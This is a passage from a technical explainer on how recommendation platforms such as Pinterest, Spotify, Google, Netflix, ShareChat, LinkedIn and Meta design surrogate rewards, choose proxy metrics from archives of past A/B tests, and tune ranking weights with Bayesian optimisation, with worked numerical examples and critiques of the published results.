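They measured the spread of a user's viewing across topics by entropy, which is 0 for someone who watches a single topic, about 0.69 for someone who divides their viewing equally between two, and about 1.61 for an equal split among five. They multiplied an item's reward by about 1.28 if it raised entropy by 0.05, and by 0.78 if it lowered entropy by 0.05. An item that the user ignored earned nothing, however unusual its topic. For the other surrogate, they increased the reward elevenfold if the user came back to the home page within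 a set time and found something to watch properly.

Pinterest calls its versions downstream rewards, because they credit a Pin with what the user does after seeing it. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same visit, giving less credit to those that come after more steps. If each step reduces the credit by a tenth and all actions have the same basic value, a Pin gets 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 when the user saves a different Pin on the first step and downloads another on the third.

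A second reward penalises Pins that people enlarge and abandon almost at once, without doing anything more purposeful afterwards. Pinterest found that after enlarging a Pin for less than a second, people were more likely to leave and less likely to save anything. These brief closeups are about as common as saves, so the model has plenty of examples to learn from.

The model earns the third reward when a user starts using the service for something new, such as looking for recipes after only ever looking for furniture. Pinterest represents each Pin, and each group of the user's past interests, as a list of numbers. It treats a Pin as new to the user if its similarity to every group is below 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The model earns the reward only if the user also engages with the Pin.

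For the first two rewards, Pinterest trains the ranking model to predict the reward for each Pin and adds the prediction to the weighted sum in its value model, with a negative weight for abandoned closeups. It uses a search program to choose weights that hold immediate engagement steady while improving measures of retention. For new uses, it instead doubles the importance of the relevant examples when training the model.

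### What happened when real users saw the new rankings

In Google's live tests, rewarding a wider spread of topics raised both a measure of users' overall enjoyment and a proxy for how often they would visit in the long run, and these gains grew during the test. The home-page reward also made people visit more often, mainly those who had been visiting least. Wang and colleagues presented these gains in charts but did not state their size in the text. The first test relied on a proxy for long-term visits, so it could not fully show whether the surrogate works over many months.

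Pinterest published results from home-feed experiments that each covered 1.5% of traffic for three or four weeks. It reported separate results for "core" users and others, groups it defines by how people use the service.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
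| Abandoned closeups (negative) | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

Pinterest says all of these are statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals. If it used the usual 95% standard, the interval for a gain of 0.10% could run from just above zero to just under 0.20%.

A more serious problem is that a session counts as "successful" if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes searching, saving and enlarging a Pin, so a visit whose only event was one of the abandoned closeups would count. Pinterest's evidence linking successful sessions to weekly active users is again a correlation. More directly, weekly active users rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session reward, and by about 0.11% when Pinterest used downstream rewards to rank notifications. These results are encouraging for a service of this size, but they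 cover weeks, and the argument for the rewards is about what happens later.

The reward for new uses did at least change the behaviour it targeted. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more uses rose by 0.18%, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%.

Pinterest's first version of the negative reward counted any closeup under one second as abandoned, for all users. Overall home feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention trending down among users outside the core group. People were also using other parts of Pinterest less. The company's logs showed that, for non-core users, closeups became much more likely to lead to further action at around half a second, so the one-second threshold had probably penalised some Pins that interested them. Pinterest then ran a month-long test with a threshold of half a second for non-core users and one second for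 core users. Both groups showed positive trends, and people hid and reported fewer Pins. A surrogate that works for regular users can therefore fail for the people the company most wants to bring back, even when the overall average improves.

### Updating a forecast as the evidence comes in

Spotify made the problem of credit smaller by asking a narrower question. Instead of predicting whether someone will return to the app, it predicts whether they will return to a particular podcast. It scores each podcast that a person hasn't heard before as follows:

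score = chance that the person tries it × expected days of listening over the next 60 days if they do

A show that 10% of people would try and then listen to on 2 days scores 0.2. A show that 4% would try and then listen to on 10 days scores 0.4, so it ranks higher. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In one A/B test, the method raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% among affected users over 60 days. That figure isn't comparable with Pinterest's because it excludes listening that didn't come from recommendations, and some of the extra listening may have replaced other listening. A larger experiment found significant improvements for the app as a whole.

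The method works less well for new shows, because nobody can have a 60-day record with a podcast that came out last week. Until then, the system uses the same fixed estimate for every new show. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, replaced the wait with a forecast that is updated every day. They used past shows to learn how listening on each of the 60 days relates to listening on the others. A new show starts with a forecast based on past shows, and the system revises it as it records whether the first listeners come back.

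Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that past shows averaged 6 days of listening, with a variance of 4 between shows. After ten days, the behaviour of a new show's listeners points to 12 days, with an error variance of 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance, so that early evidence counts more if it has been more reliable in the past, gives a forecast of 10 days. If a month of evidence still points to 12 days but its error variance has fallen to 0.5, the forecast rises to about 11.3.

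This requires less of the early evidence than the validity condition does, because the first few days of listening are part of the 60-day total and don't have to be a perfect surrogate for it. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the average amount of listening their system loses by not always recommending the best show. If early evidence halves the remaining uncertainty about a show, measured as a standard deviation, this limit roughly halves. If the early evidence is worthless, the limit is the same as for a system that waits the full 60 days.

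The researchers tested the method in simulations based on real listening records for 200 shows. One rival system judged shows by whether people came back the day after discovering them. It did badly and fell further behind throughout the simulation. The daily forecast did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days immediately, but without the history of past shows it was little better than waiting for the 60 days to pass. Spotify then compared the daily forecast with its existing method in a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The researchers report substantial improvements, and Spotify now uses the forecast to recommend podcasts.

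Confounding could still affect Spotify's estimates of how well a show keeps its listeners, because they combine data from everyone who discovered the show anywhere in the app. People who searched for a show by name probably like it more than people who tapped on a recommendation, so a show with many existing fans may look better at keeping new listeners than it is.

### Which steps are automatic

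Software automates most of the middle of this process. At Pinterest, it combines the basic measures into candidates, scores them against later activity, and searches for the weights. The company has also rebuilt the system that calculates rewards, cutting the time from idea to experiment from about three weeks to two days. This makes it practical to try many more rewards, but trying more also increases the likelihood that one will succeed by chance.

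People still choose the inputs. They wrote the initial list of behaviours, and software can't select a behaviour that nobody thought to record. They also defined what counts as a returning user and turned the best candidates into three rewards. At Spotify, people supplied the idea that long-term use grows out of habits with particular shows. In illustrative offline tests, building this idea into the model reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a more general method.

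People also chose retention as the goal. The Google researchers describe return visits as only one aspect of a good long-term experience. None of these screens can show whether coming back reflects a benefit to the user, or whether encouraging a behaviour will bring people back. Past A/B tests are better evidence on the second point because they compare randomly assigned groups, and some companies now build their test metrics from archives of these tests.

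## Building a fast test metric from past experiments

A finished A/B test shows how one change affected every metric the company tracked. A company with hundreds of these results can search them for a proxy metric that moves within a week or two and would have led to the same decisions as its north star metric. Random assignment of users to versions avoids a problem with ordinary logs, where clicking can look helpful just because heavy users click more.

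*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large technology company usually tests an idea. A team tries it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks, then takes the results to a launch review. The north star metric is often inconclusive in that time, either because the effect is too small to distinguish from noise or users haven't yet adjusted to the change.

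A good proxy must be sensitive, meaning that it often shows a statistically significant effect, and its effects must agree with those on the north star metric. These two properties tend to conflict. When Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics over more than 300 tests of a Google recommendation system, the more sensitive metrics generally correlated less with the later effect on the north star. The north star itself, measured early in the test, was the least sensitive metric.

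### Google's measure of proxy quality

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put both properties into one number. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the true effect of a change on the north star, which nobody observes, and the measured effect on the proxy, which the team will act on. The measured effect differs from the true one because of chance differences between the groups of users:

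measured proxy effect = true proxy effect + noise

This noise is unrelated to the true effect on the north star. It therefore leaves the covariance between the two effects unchanged, but it adds to the variance of the measured proxy effects. If N and P are the true effects on the north star and the proxy, and their variances describe how much those effects differ from one test to another, then

quality = Cov(N, P) ÷ √[Var(N) × (Var(P) + noise variance)]

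Dividing the top and bottom by √[Var(N) × Var(P)] gives

quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ Var(P))

The numerator rewards agreement and the denominator penalises a lack of sensitivity. Noise variance falls in proportion to the number of users, so the same proxy has a higher quality in a larger test. Here are two invented proxies:

| | Correlation of true effects | Noise ratio | Quality | Quality with ten times the users |
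|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned but noisy | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9 ÷ √9 = 0.30 | 0.9 ÷ √1.8 = 0.67 |
| Steadier but less aligned | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 ÷ √1.25 = 0.45 | 0.5 ÷ √1.025 = 0.49 |

The steadier proxy is better in the small test, but the aligned one is better once a test has more than about 3.2 times the original number of users, as the large test does. A company that uses one proxy for tests of every size will therefore sometimes use the wrong one.

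Tripuraneni and colleagues also relate quality to the chance of getting the direction right. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the measured proxy effect has the same sign as the true north star effect with probability

½ + arcsin(quality) ÷ π

A quality of 0.30 gives about 60%, and 0.67 gives about 73%. These figures cover every test, including the many where the measured effect is close to zero, so a team that acts only on significant results should do better.

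### Separating true effects from shared noise

The formula uses the correlation between true effects, but the archive contains only measured effects. A company measures both metrics on the same users, so if more of the keen users happen to land in one group, that group will have more clicks and more return visits, whatever the change did. The measured effects on two metrics can therefore be correlated even across a set of A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. At Google, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the north star.

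Tripuraneni and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the true effects in all tests come from one common distribution. The covariance of the measured effects is then the covariance of the true effects plus that of the noise. A company can estimate the noise covariance from the variation among users within each test, then use a statistical model to recover the covariance of the true effects. The researchers illustrate the method with artificial data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The noise has twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53, which would make a poor proxy seem better than it is.

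Removing the shared noise can make the choice of proxy worse. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 tests and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. He gives an example in which proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the measured figures are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise recovers the true figures exactly, but it reduces the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2. The random error from having few tests stays the same size, so the company would need 16 times as many tests to rank A above B as reliably as before.

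This happens only if the better proxy also has more shared noise. That was broadly true at Zalando, where ranking the candidates by shared noise gave an order similar to ranking them by true agreement (a rank correlation of 0.65). In simulations that Provenzano built to resemble the archive, the uncorrected correlation put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% to 73% for methods that removed all the shared noise. On real tests that he had held back, the methods ranked in nearly the order the simulations predicted, although no single difference between them was statistically significant.

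For a feed, the opposite pattern is quite plausible. People who click more usually also watch more, but clickbait can raise clicks while lowering viewing. Shared noise would then make clicks look like a better proxy than they are, and a company would be right to remove it. To check for this, Provenzano splits the users in each past test into two random halves and compares the proxy effect in one half with the north star effect in the other. The halves contain different people, so their noise is unrelated.

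His results also show that an archive of many tests can contain little information. Only about 10% of the variation in Zalando's measured north star effects came from real differences between changes. A few tests had much larger proxy effects than the rest and dominated the estimates, so for a typical candidate proxy, the 262 tests provided only about as much information as ten.

### Combining several proxies

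Companies can also combine several proxies into a weighted average. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that give the average the highest quality, which is equivalent to the standard finance problem of choosing a portfolio with high returns relative to its risk. Each proxy's covariance with the north star corresponds to the return, and the variance of the measured proxy effects, including noise, corresponds to the risk. Two proxies that nearly duplicate each other won't both get large weights, just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that always rise and fall together.

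Suppose the true effects of the two invented proxies have equal variances and a correlation of 0.45, and their noise is independent. In the small test, the best average puts 18% of the weight on the aligned proxy and 82% on the steadier one, for a quality of 0.51. With ten times as many users, the aligned proxy gets 58% of the weight and quality rises to 0.73. Both averages are better than either proxy alone. A company can calculate the weights before a test starts, since all it needs to know about the test is how many users it will include.

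The researchers tried the method on 307 tests from a recommendation system, with three proxies that experts had picked by hand. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had used every test for evaluation. They compared the result with an earlier Google method that uses the same weights for every test. The earlier method maximises a "proxy score", calculated as follows:

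proxy score = (tests where both metrics moved significantly in the same direction − tests where they moved significantly in opposite directions) ÷ tests where the north star moved significantly

| Metric | Tests with a significant result | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on test size | 18.1% | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Fixed weights | 18.2% | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 6.2% | 0.611 | 0.174 |
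| Proxy 2 alone | 36.8% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 16.6% | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Proxy 2 gave significant results twice as often as either combination, but its low proxy score shows why sensitivity isn't enough. The new method's improvement over fixed weights was small. Quality rose from 0.279 to 0.302, which by the formula for matching signs increases the chance of getting the direction right from 59.0% to 59.8%. Its better proxy score is more persuasive, because the new method was designed to maximise quality and only the older one optimised for proxy score. Tripuraneni and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

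In many tests the company can also measure the north star, but the measurement is too noisy to rely on. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) calculates how much weight to give each metric in a Netflix programme where plays were the north star and clicks were the proxy. About 60% of the versions tested had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25% had a significant effect on plays. Using 15 past tests, Chou calculated that the decision should rest entirely on clicks when each group has fewer than about 2 million users. At 5 million, the typical size, clicks get 52% of the weight and plays get 48%. At 25 million, plays get about 90%.

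In Chou's simulations, the risk of launching a useless change also grew with the size of the test when a team used only a proxy, unless the proxy was perfectly aligned with the north star. With the north star alone, the risk stayed at 5%. The difference arises because a change can make people click more without affecting plays. A small test may miss the extra clicks, but a large one will almost certainly detect them, and a team that looks only at clicks will launch the change. Even so, Chou estimated that Netflix would get more plays by deciding on clicks alone than on plays alone, at every test size in the data, because plays were so noisy.

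### Trading sensitivity against agreement

Zito and colleagues let people choose how to balance sensitivity against agreement. Their program looks for weighted averages that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other average is better on one property without being worse on the other. It divides the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and searches each band for the average with the highest correlation with the long-term north star effect. The team then picks one of these averages. Averages with higher agreement put most of their weight on the early north star, while those with higher sensitivity rely on metrics close to the feature under test, such as whether someone found a satisfying video on the home page.

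The north star was daily active users. The researchers fitted their proxy on 300 tests that each lasted 30 days, and counted the last seven days as the long term. They used it on more than 500 related tests over the next six months. The proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the early north star. In the tests where the long-term effect on the north star was significant, the proxy had detected an effect in 72% and the early north star in about 40%. The proxy and the north star did not show significant effects in opposite directions in any of these tests. The researchers have seen that happen in other analyses, but in less than 1% of experiments.

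These are strong results, and they are more convincing because the tests came after the researchers had fixed the weights. But agreement is visible only when the north star moves clearly, which is rare. Since the proxy can't be significant in more than 100% of tests, the 8.5-fold gain implies that the early north star was significant in at most 12%. A simulated set of 1,000 tests, which Zito and colleagues use to explain the proxy score, shows what this leaves unchecked:

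| | North star fell | North star showed no clear effect | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fell | 34 | 203 | 3 |
| Proxy showed no clear effect | 15 | 571 | 5 |
| Proxy rose | 0 | 93 | 76 |

The proxy score here is (110 − 3) ÷ 133, or 0.80. But 296 of the 409 tests with a clear proxy result had no clear north star effect to compare it with. Most of the extra decisions that a sensitive proxy allows come from tests like these.

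In Zito and colleagues' real tests, the average north star effect in these unclear cases was positive when the proxy had risen, so launching such changes should help on average. Some individual launches could still do harm. Google therefore uses long-term holdbacks, in which it withholds all the changes launched because of the proxy from one group of users and compares that group with everyone else. It found some launches with small negative effects this way.

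### ShareChat's learned metrics

A proxy makes a sign error when it shows a statistically significant result in the opposite direction from the true effect on the north star. This can lead the company to launch a harmful change, whereas a proxy that misses an effect loses the company time. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, tried to avoid sign errors when they trained metrics for ShareChat and Moj, two short-video apps with more than 160 million monthly users each.

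Like Google's proxies, their metric is a weighted sum of existing ones. They judge it by its z-score, which compares the difference between two versions with the uncertainty in that difference:

z = (metric under A − metric under B) ÷ standard error of the difference

A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A metric whose z-score is twice as large needs a quarter as many users to reach the same confidence.

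An earlier method, developed for the search engine Yandex, chose the weights that gave the highest average z-score over past tests. Jeunen and Ustimenko illustrate the problem with this method by comparing three metrics on two tests in which version A was truly better. The p-values here are one-sided. They are near 0 when the metric gives strong evidence for A, 0.5 when it shows no difference, and near 1 when it gives strong evidence for B.

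| | z in test 1 | z in test 2 | Average z | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.024 |
| Metric 2 | 1.90 | 3.50 | 2.70 | 0.014 |
| Metric 3 | −2.58 | 8.00 | 2.71 | 0.498 |

Metric 3 has the highest average z-score, although it makes a sign error in the first test. (The paper prints its average as 5.29, which ignores the minus sign.) Its very high score in the second test makes up for the error, but scoring that high has no practical value, because a z-score of 3.5 would have been enough to launch the change.

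Jeunen and Ustimenko therefore minimise the average p-value instead. Raising a z-score from 3.5 to 8 lowers the p-value by only about 0.0002, so the average falls more when the metric improves on tests where its result is still uncertain or wrong. They also tried minimising −p × log(1 − p), which penalises sign errors more heavily. The sign error in the table counts about twice as much as a result showing no difference under plain p-values (0.995 against 0.5), and about 15 times as much under the second formula (5.3 against 0.35).

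The researchers trained the metrics on 153 pairs of versions that the two apps had compared in 2023, with outcomes labelled by hand by staff. In 58 pairs, staff judged one version to be better, typically because the north star or a guardrail metric had improved significantly. They had confirmed this by repeating the test, watching a long-term holdback or deliberately making one version worse. The other pairs had no clear winner, and staff included them only if they had a very strong intuition that the change had an effect. The researchers also had more than 25,000 A/A comparisons for measuring false alarms. Because 153 pairs is a small training set, they used only ten of about 100 available metrics as inputs.

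They tested each metric on pairs it had not been trained on. On ShareChat, the metric trained for a high average z-score had the highest average, 7.55, although it also made significant sign errors. The metric trained with the heavier penalty averaged 4.33, but its median was higher (3.17 against 2.67), so it did better in a typical test. Neither of the metrics trained on p-values made a sign error. This is encouraging, but a metric with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in 58 tests.

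Power is the share of real differences that a metric detects. Used alone, the learned metrics had up to 78% more power than the north star, and 67% more at the usual 5% significance level, but they were not significantly better than ShareChat's best existing proxy. Jeunen and Ustimenko propose adding a learned metric to the north star and the best proxy, not replacing them, and acting if any of the three gives a significant result. Checking three metrics creates three chances of a false alarm, so each has to meet a stricter significance level, such as 1.7% instead of 5%.

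Together, the metrics had up to 210% more statistical power than the north star alone, or 133% more at the 5% significance level. Adding the learned metric to the north star and proxy improved power by 25–30%, so much of the gain came from a proxy ShareChat already had. The company could also keep its previous level of confidence with as little as 12% of the users, and on Moj it needed about a twelfth of them.

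Existing metrics can work well by themselves. A companion paper, *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024), checked three ordinary proxies against ShareChat's past tests: daily active users, a count of users and days with at least one positive engagement, and time spent. It found no sign errors for any of them. Using all three reduced missed effects by 35% compared with using daily active users alone, or cut the number of users needed by a factor of 3.5.

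Other familiar metrics did make sign errors, and Jeunen and Ustimenko identify two common causes. One is using ratios. If a change raises video plays by 10% and likes by 5%, likes per play fall by about 4.5%, even though people are doing more of both. The other is counting every event equally, which lets a few very active users determine the total. Counting the days on which each user played at least a certain number of videos worked better.

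The researchers would also like to use learned metrics as rewards for training ranking models. This would require more of the metric than testing does, because tests only use it to evaluate changes that people made for other reasons. Training would push the model towards whatever raises the metric, including behaviour that none of the 153 pairs had produced.

### Checking a proxy group by group

Pinterest's penalty for abandoned closeups improved the overall figures while engagement fell among users outside its core group. A proxy can fail in the same way, agreeing with the north star overall but moving in the wrong direction for new users. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a reliability score that takes this into account:

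reliability = 0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × share of tests with matching signs + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

The correlation between the proxy effects and the long-term effects is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Fragility is the share of user groups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect. Amudala chose the three weights by judgement.

The check for fragile groups is useful, but the evidence for the score is weak. All 80 A/B tests in the paper are simulated from public data. Amudala made 50 by randomly dividing one large advertising trial into parts, and 30 from records of a short-video app, treating personalised recommendations as one version and random ones as the other. The best proxy led to the same decision as the long-term outcome in 98.4% of cases, averaged across the two datasets. But the long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising tests and 29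 of the 30 video tests, so a company that launched everything would have scored just as well. The method also picked the same proxy as plain correlation.

The design creates another problem for the advertising tests because random parts of one trial all have the same true effect. Any differences between their results come from sampling noise, so the correlation that makes up 60% of the reliability score must reflect shared noise, which Google's method tries to remove.

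Fragility was 13% in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Amudala attributes this to recommendations affecting light and heavy users differently, which fits what Pinterest found. But results from small groups are noisy, and some will show an effect in the wrong direction by chance. Amudala didn't correct for this, so part of the 68% is probably noise.

Real tests give better evidence that fast metrics can support good, though imperfect, decisions. Amudala cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which Zhang, Zhao and others combined early outcomes into a forecast of later ones. Results after 14 days were consistent with those after 63 days in 95% of cases, and 79% of the launch recommendations based on the early forecast were correct.

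### When past tests are a poor guide

All of these methods assume that the next change will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own archive. The assumption is reasonable for a team that keeps making small adjustments to the same ranking system. Google refits Zito and colleagues' proxy every five to six months in case the relationship between the metrics has changed.

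Refitting the proxy doesn't help with a new kind of change. Suppose nearly every test in an archive made recommendations more relevant, so that viewing time and return visits rose together. The company then tests a feature that starts the next video automatically. Viewing time rises, partly because people now have to do something to stop watching. The proxy gives these minutes the same weight as minutes spent on better recommendations, and the measured effect will look as reliable as any other. The company has to run the test for longer or keep a holdback to find out whether return visits also rise.

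Even when new changes resemble the old ones, a metric built from the archive still reflects the company's past goals. A proxy fitted to daily active users will at best predict daily active users. If Facebook had judged experiments by that measure, its archive would have recorded the 2018 change to its weights as a success, even though many users felt that their feeds had got worse. A program trained on the archive would then look for early signs of similar changes. Staff can consider other factors if they label outcomes by hand, but this also puts their idea of success into the training data.

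The metric also depends on which past tests are in the archive. These are the ideas that teams thought worth trying, usually to raise the metrics by which the company judged those teams. If nobody ever tested a feed that people use less but value more, the archive can't show which early measure would have detected the benefit. Zito and colleagues report that many of the best components for their proxy were metrics that Google's engineers already used informally. This supports the engineers' judgement, but it also means that the search mostly confirmed existing ideas about what to measure.

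A successful proxy also changes later tests. Once teams know which metric decides a launch, they have a reason to propose changes that raise it, whether or not these help the north star. Google has added some of the signals it found during this work directly to its ranking models, which Zito and colleagues say led to several launches that improved users' long-term experience. But a ranking model that optimises for those signals may raise them in ways that didn't occur in the original 300 tests, so their past correlation with daily active users is weaker evidence about the new system.

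## Setting the weights and the formula automatically

With a fast test metric, a company can find out within a week or two which of several sets of weights works best, but it still has to decide which sets to try. Suppose a value model has ten weights. The company can fix one of them, because only the ratios matter. If each of the other nine can take five levels, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Meta that compare 8 to 64 versions at once, and Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) reports test lengths of a week or more. At 64 versions a week, trying every combination would take about 585 years.

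Facebook (2018) described the usual manual approach as a series of small searches, each over one parameter. This can miss good settings when the effect of one weight depends on another. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in the target:

| | Video weight unchanged | Video weight raised |
|---|---|---|
| Comment weight unchanged | 0 | −1 |
| Comment weight raised | −1 | +2 |

If raising either of two weights alone causes a loss but raising both together helps, an engineer who tests one weight at a time will leave both unchanged.

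### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a search that fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next setting to try. The company first tests a batch of settings, spread over the whole range, on real users. The program then fits the model to the results. For any setting, tested or not, the model gives a predicted result and the uncertainty in that prediction.

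The usual model for the surface is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar results. In a common version, the correlation between the results of two settings is

exp[−½ × (distance between the settings ÷ length scale)²]

The program estimates the length scale from the trials. A long length scale means that results change slowly as the weights change. Feng and colleagues found that the model generally fits A/B tests well. Each result is an average over up to millions of users, so a small change in a weight usually produces a small change in the average.

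Suppose a company has tested only one comment weight, 10, and measured a result of 1 with no error. Before the test, it expected results of around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the length scale is 5, the surface gives these predictions:

| Comment weight | Predicted result | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
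| 25 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. A weight of 11 will probably do about as well as 10, so its expected improvement is small. The result at 25 is the most uncertain, but most of the plausible results there are below 1. Of these four weights, the program would therefore try 15 next. It then adds the new result, refits the surface and repeats until it stops finding improvements or the company runs out of time.

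Live tests are noisy, so the company doesn't know exactly how good its best past setting was. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) therefore averages the expected improvement over the plausible true results of past tests. It also fits a separate surface to each guardrail metric, and counts an improvement only if the setting satisfies all the guardrails. In the simplest case, this means multiplying the expected improvement by the probability that the guardrails hold. If that probability were 30% for a weight of 15 and 90% for a weight of 11, the scores would be about 0.05 and 0.06, and the program would try 11 first.

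### Early systems at Facebook and LinkedIn

Letham and Bakshy used this method to tune Facebook's News Feed. One goal they mention is to maximise a measure of meaningful interactions while keeping other outcomes within limits.

With 10 to 20 parameters to tune, Facebook often couldn't run enough live tests to fit a useful surface, so the researchers added a simulator. It replayed past sessions with different parameters and added up the existing models' predictions for the posts the feed would have shown. This estimated outcomes such as the total number of comments without showing the new ranking to anyone.

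The simulator's results correlated with live test results, but it tended to overestimate effects, and its errors grew as the settings moved further from the current ones. Letham and Bakshy think this is probably because the simulator doesn't model people's limited time and attention. A feed with twice as many posts that someone might comment on won't get twice as many comments if that person has only ten minutes.

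They therefore fitted one model to the live and simulated results together, and this model also estimates how the two are related. If the simulator predicted gains of 2, 4 and 6 for three settings, and live tests found 1, 2 and 3, the model would roughly halve the simulator's predictions. It can also estimate a bias that changes gradually from one setting to another, as long as the company has some live results for comparison.

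The researchers checked this on 11 tuning projects, each with 20 live tests, 100 simulated tests and nine outcomes. They removed each live test in turn and predicted its results from the others. For most of the 99 outcomes, a surface fitted to live tests alone predicted little better than the average did. Adding the simulated tests gave useful predictions for most outcomes and predictions at least as good as those from live tests alone for all 99.

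In one project, the program tuned 13 parameters under three guardrails. Most of the first 20 settings tested live broke a guardrail, and none of the others beat the existing setting, which staff had tuned by hand. The program then proposed 30 settings at a time, tried them in the simulator and chose about ten for live testing. After two of these rounds, and 40 live tests in total, it had found settings that satisfied the guardrails and did significantly better than the hand-tuned one. The simulator also removed some poor settings before users saw them.

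Letham and Bakshy present this and four similar projects as typical of their successes, but don't say how many projects failed. Picking the best of many settings also makes the winner look better than it is. If a company tested 40 settings and none had any effect, the best would still appear about 2.2 standard errors better than the status quo, on average. The fitted surface reduces this problem by using results from neighbouring settings, but a company should still retest the winner.

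LinkedIn continually gave different users different weights. *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes a score that combined the predicted chance of a "viral action" (a like, comment or share) with weighted predictions of other activity on the feed and of job applications. The program maximised the share of sessions with a viral action without letting either of the other two measures fall by more than 1%.

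LinkedIn used Thompson sampling, which shows each setting to a share of users that matches its probability of being the best, so a setting with a 70% chance of being best goes to about 70% of users. LinkedIn updated these probabilities every hour, and used each member's ID to stop their feed changing whenever they refreshed the page. The program also tried some settings at random, in case it had settled on one that was only better than similar settings. In one run, the search seemed to be converging after 15 rounds, but another random trial led it towards better settings, and the result was stable by round 30.

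Agarwal and colleagues compared a setting the program found in 36 hours with the best one staff found in seven days of manual tuning. They report that the program's setting gave better trade-offs between the metrics and that the program completely replaced manual tuning. The program could work this quickly because likes and job applications happen during a visit. A 36-hour search can't measure whether people will return next month.

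LinkedIn had also tried setting a weight with a simulator alone. According to KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*, this wasn't enough, partly because the simulator relied on historical data and couldn't easily reproduce changes such as a new page design or the introduction of polls.

### How Meta tunes its systems now

Feng and colleagues name Google, Lyft, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Meta as companies that tune online systems with Bayesian optimisation. Meta (2025) reports that thousands of its developers use Ax, its open-source program for Bayesian optimisation. One use is tuning recommender systems to improve key metrics without making others worse.

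A test can take weeks, so a team usually has time for only two to four rounds. Stopping each test early would allow more rounds, but early results can be wrong. In one Meta test, the best version on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

Feng and colleagues therefore run two kinds of test at the same time. A long test, lasting two weeks for example, covers settings spread over the whole range. A series of short tests, each lasting a few days, covers settings that the program selects. The program uses the long test to estimate how early effects relate to later ones, much as Letham and Bakshy's model was fitted to correct the simulator. Four rounds of short tests take about as long as one long test.

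Meta says this reduced the time needed for tuning by more than 60% and has led to an average of more than 30 major launches a year. In simulations, some based on data from Instagram's value model, the method also found better settings than a standard search that used only short tests. But it can still miss effects that take longer than the long test to appear. The harm from removing some of Facebook's quality scores became clear only after two years.

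When the short tests last a few days, people often review the goals and trade-offs before each new batch. Meta has also run tests of only four hours, correcting for differences between times of day. With tests this short, the program runs the whole sequence without human intervention.

Feng and colleagues say that first-time users often forget to specify a guardrail. An engineer who wants to maximise the quality of uploaded videos may end up with settings that upload every video at high quality, even on poor connections, which causes more uploads to fail.

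Standard Bayesian optimisation also tends to change parameters that hardly matter, often moving them to the end of their range. Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) point out in *BONSAI* that every changed parameter gives staff more to check for harms that the chosen metrics don't cover. Their method starts with the setting that the search proposes and resets parameters to their current values one at a time, as long as the setting keeps most of its expected benefit. For example, if the proposed setting has an expected improvement of 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, the program can keep resetting parameters until the next reset would take the expected improvement below 0.18. They report that this greatly reduces the number of changes and finds settings of similar quality, but takes about one and a half times as long to compute.

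### Separating habit from interest on Instagram

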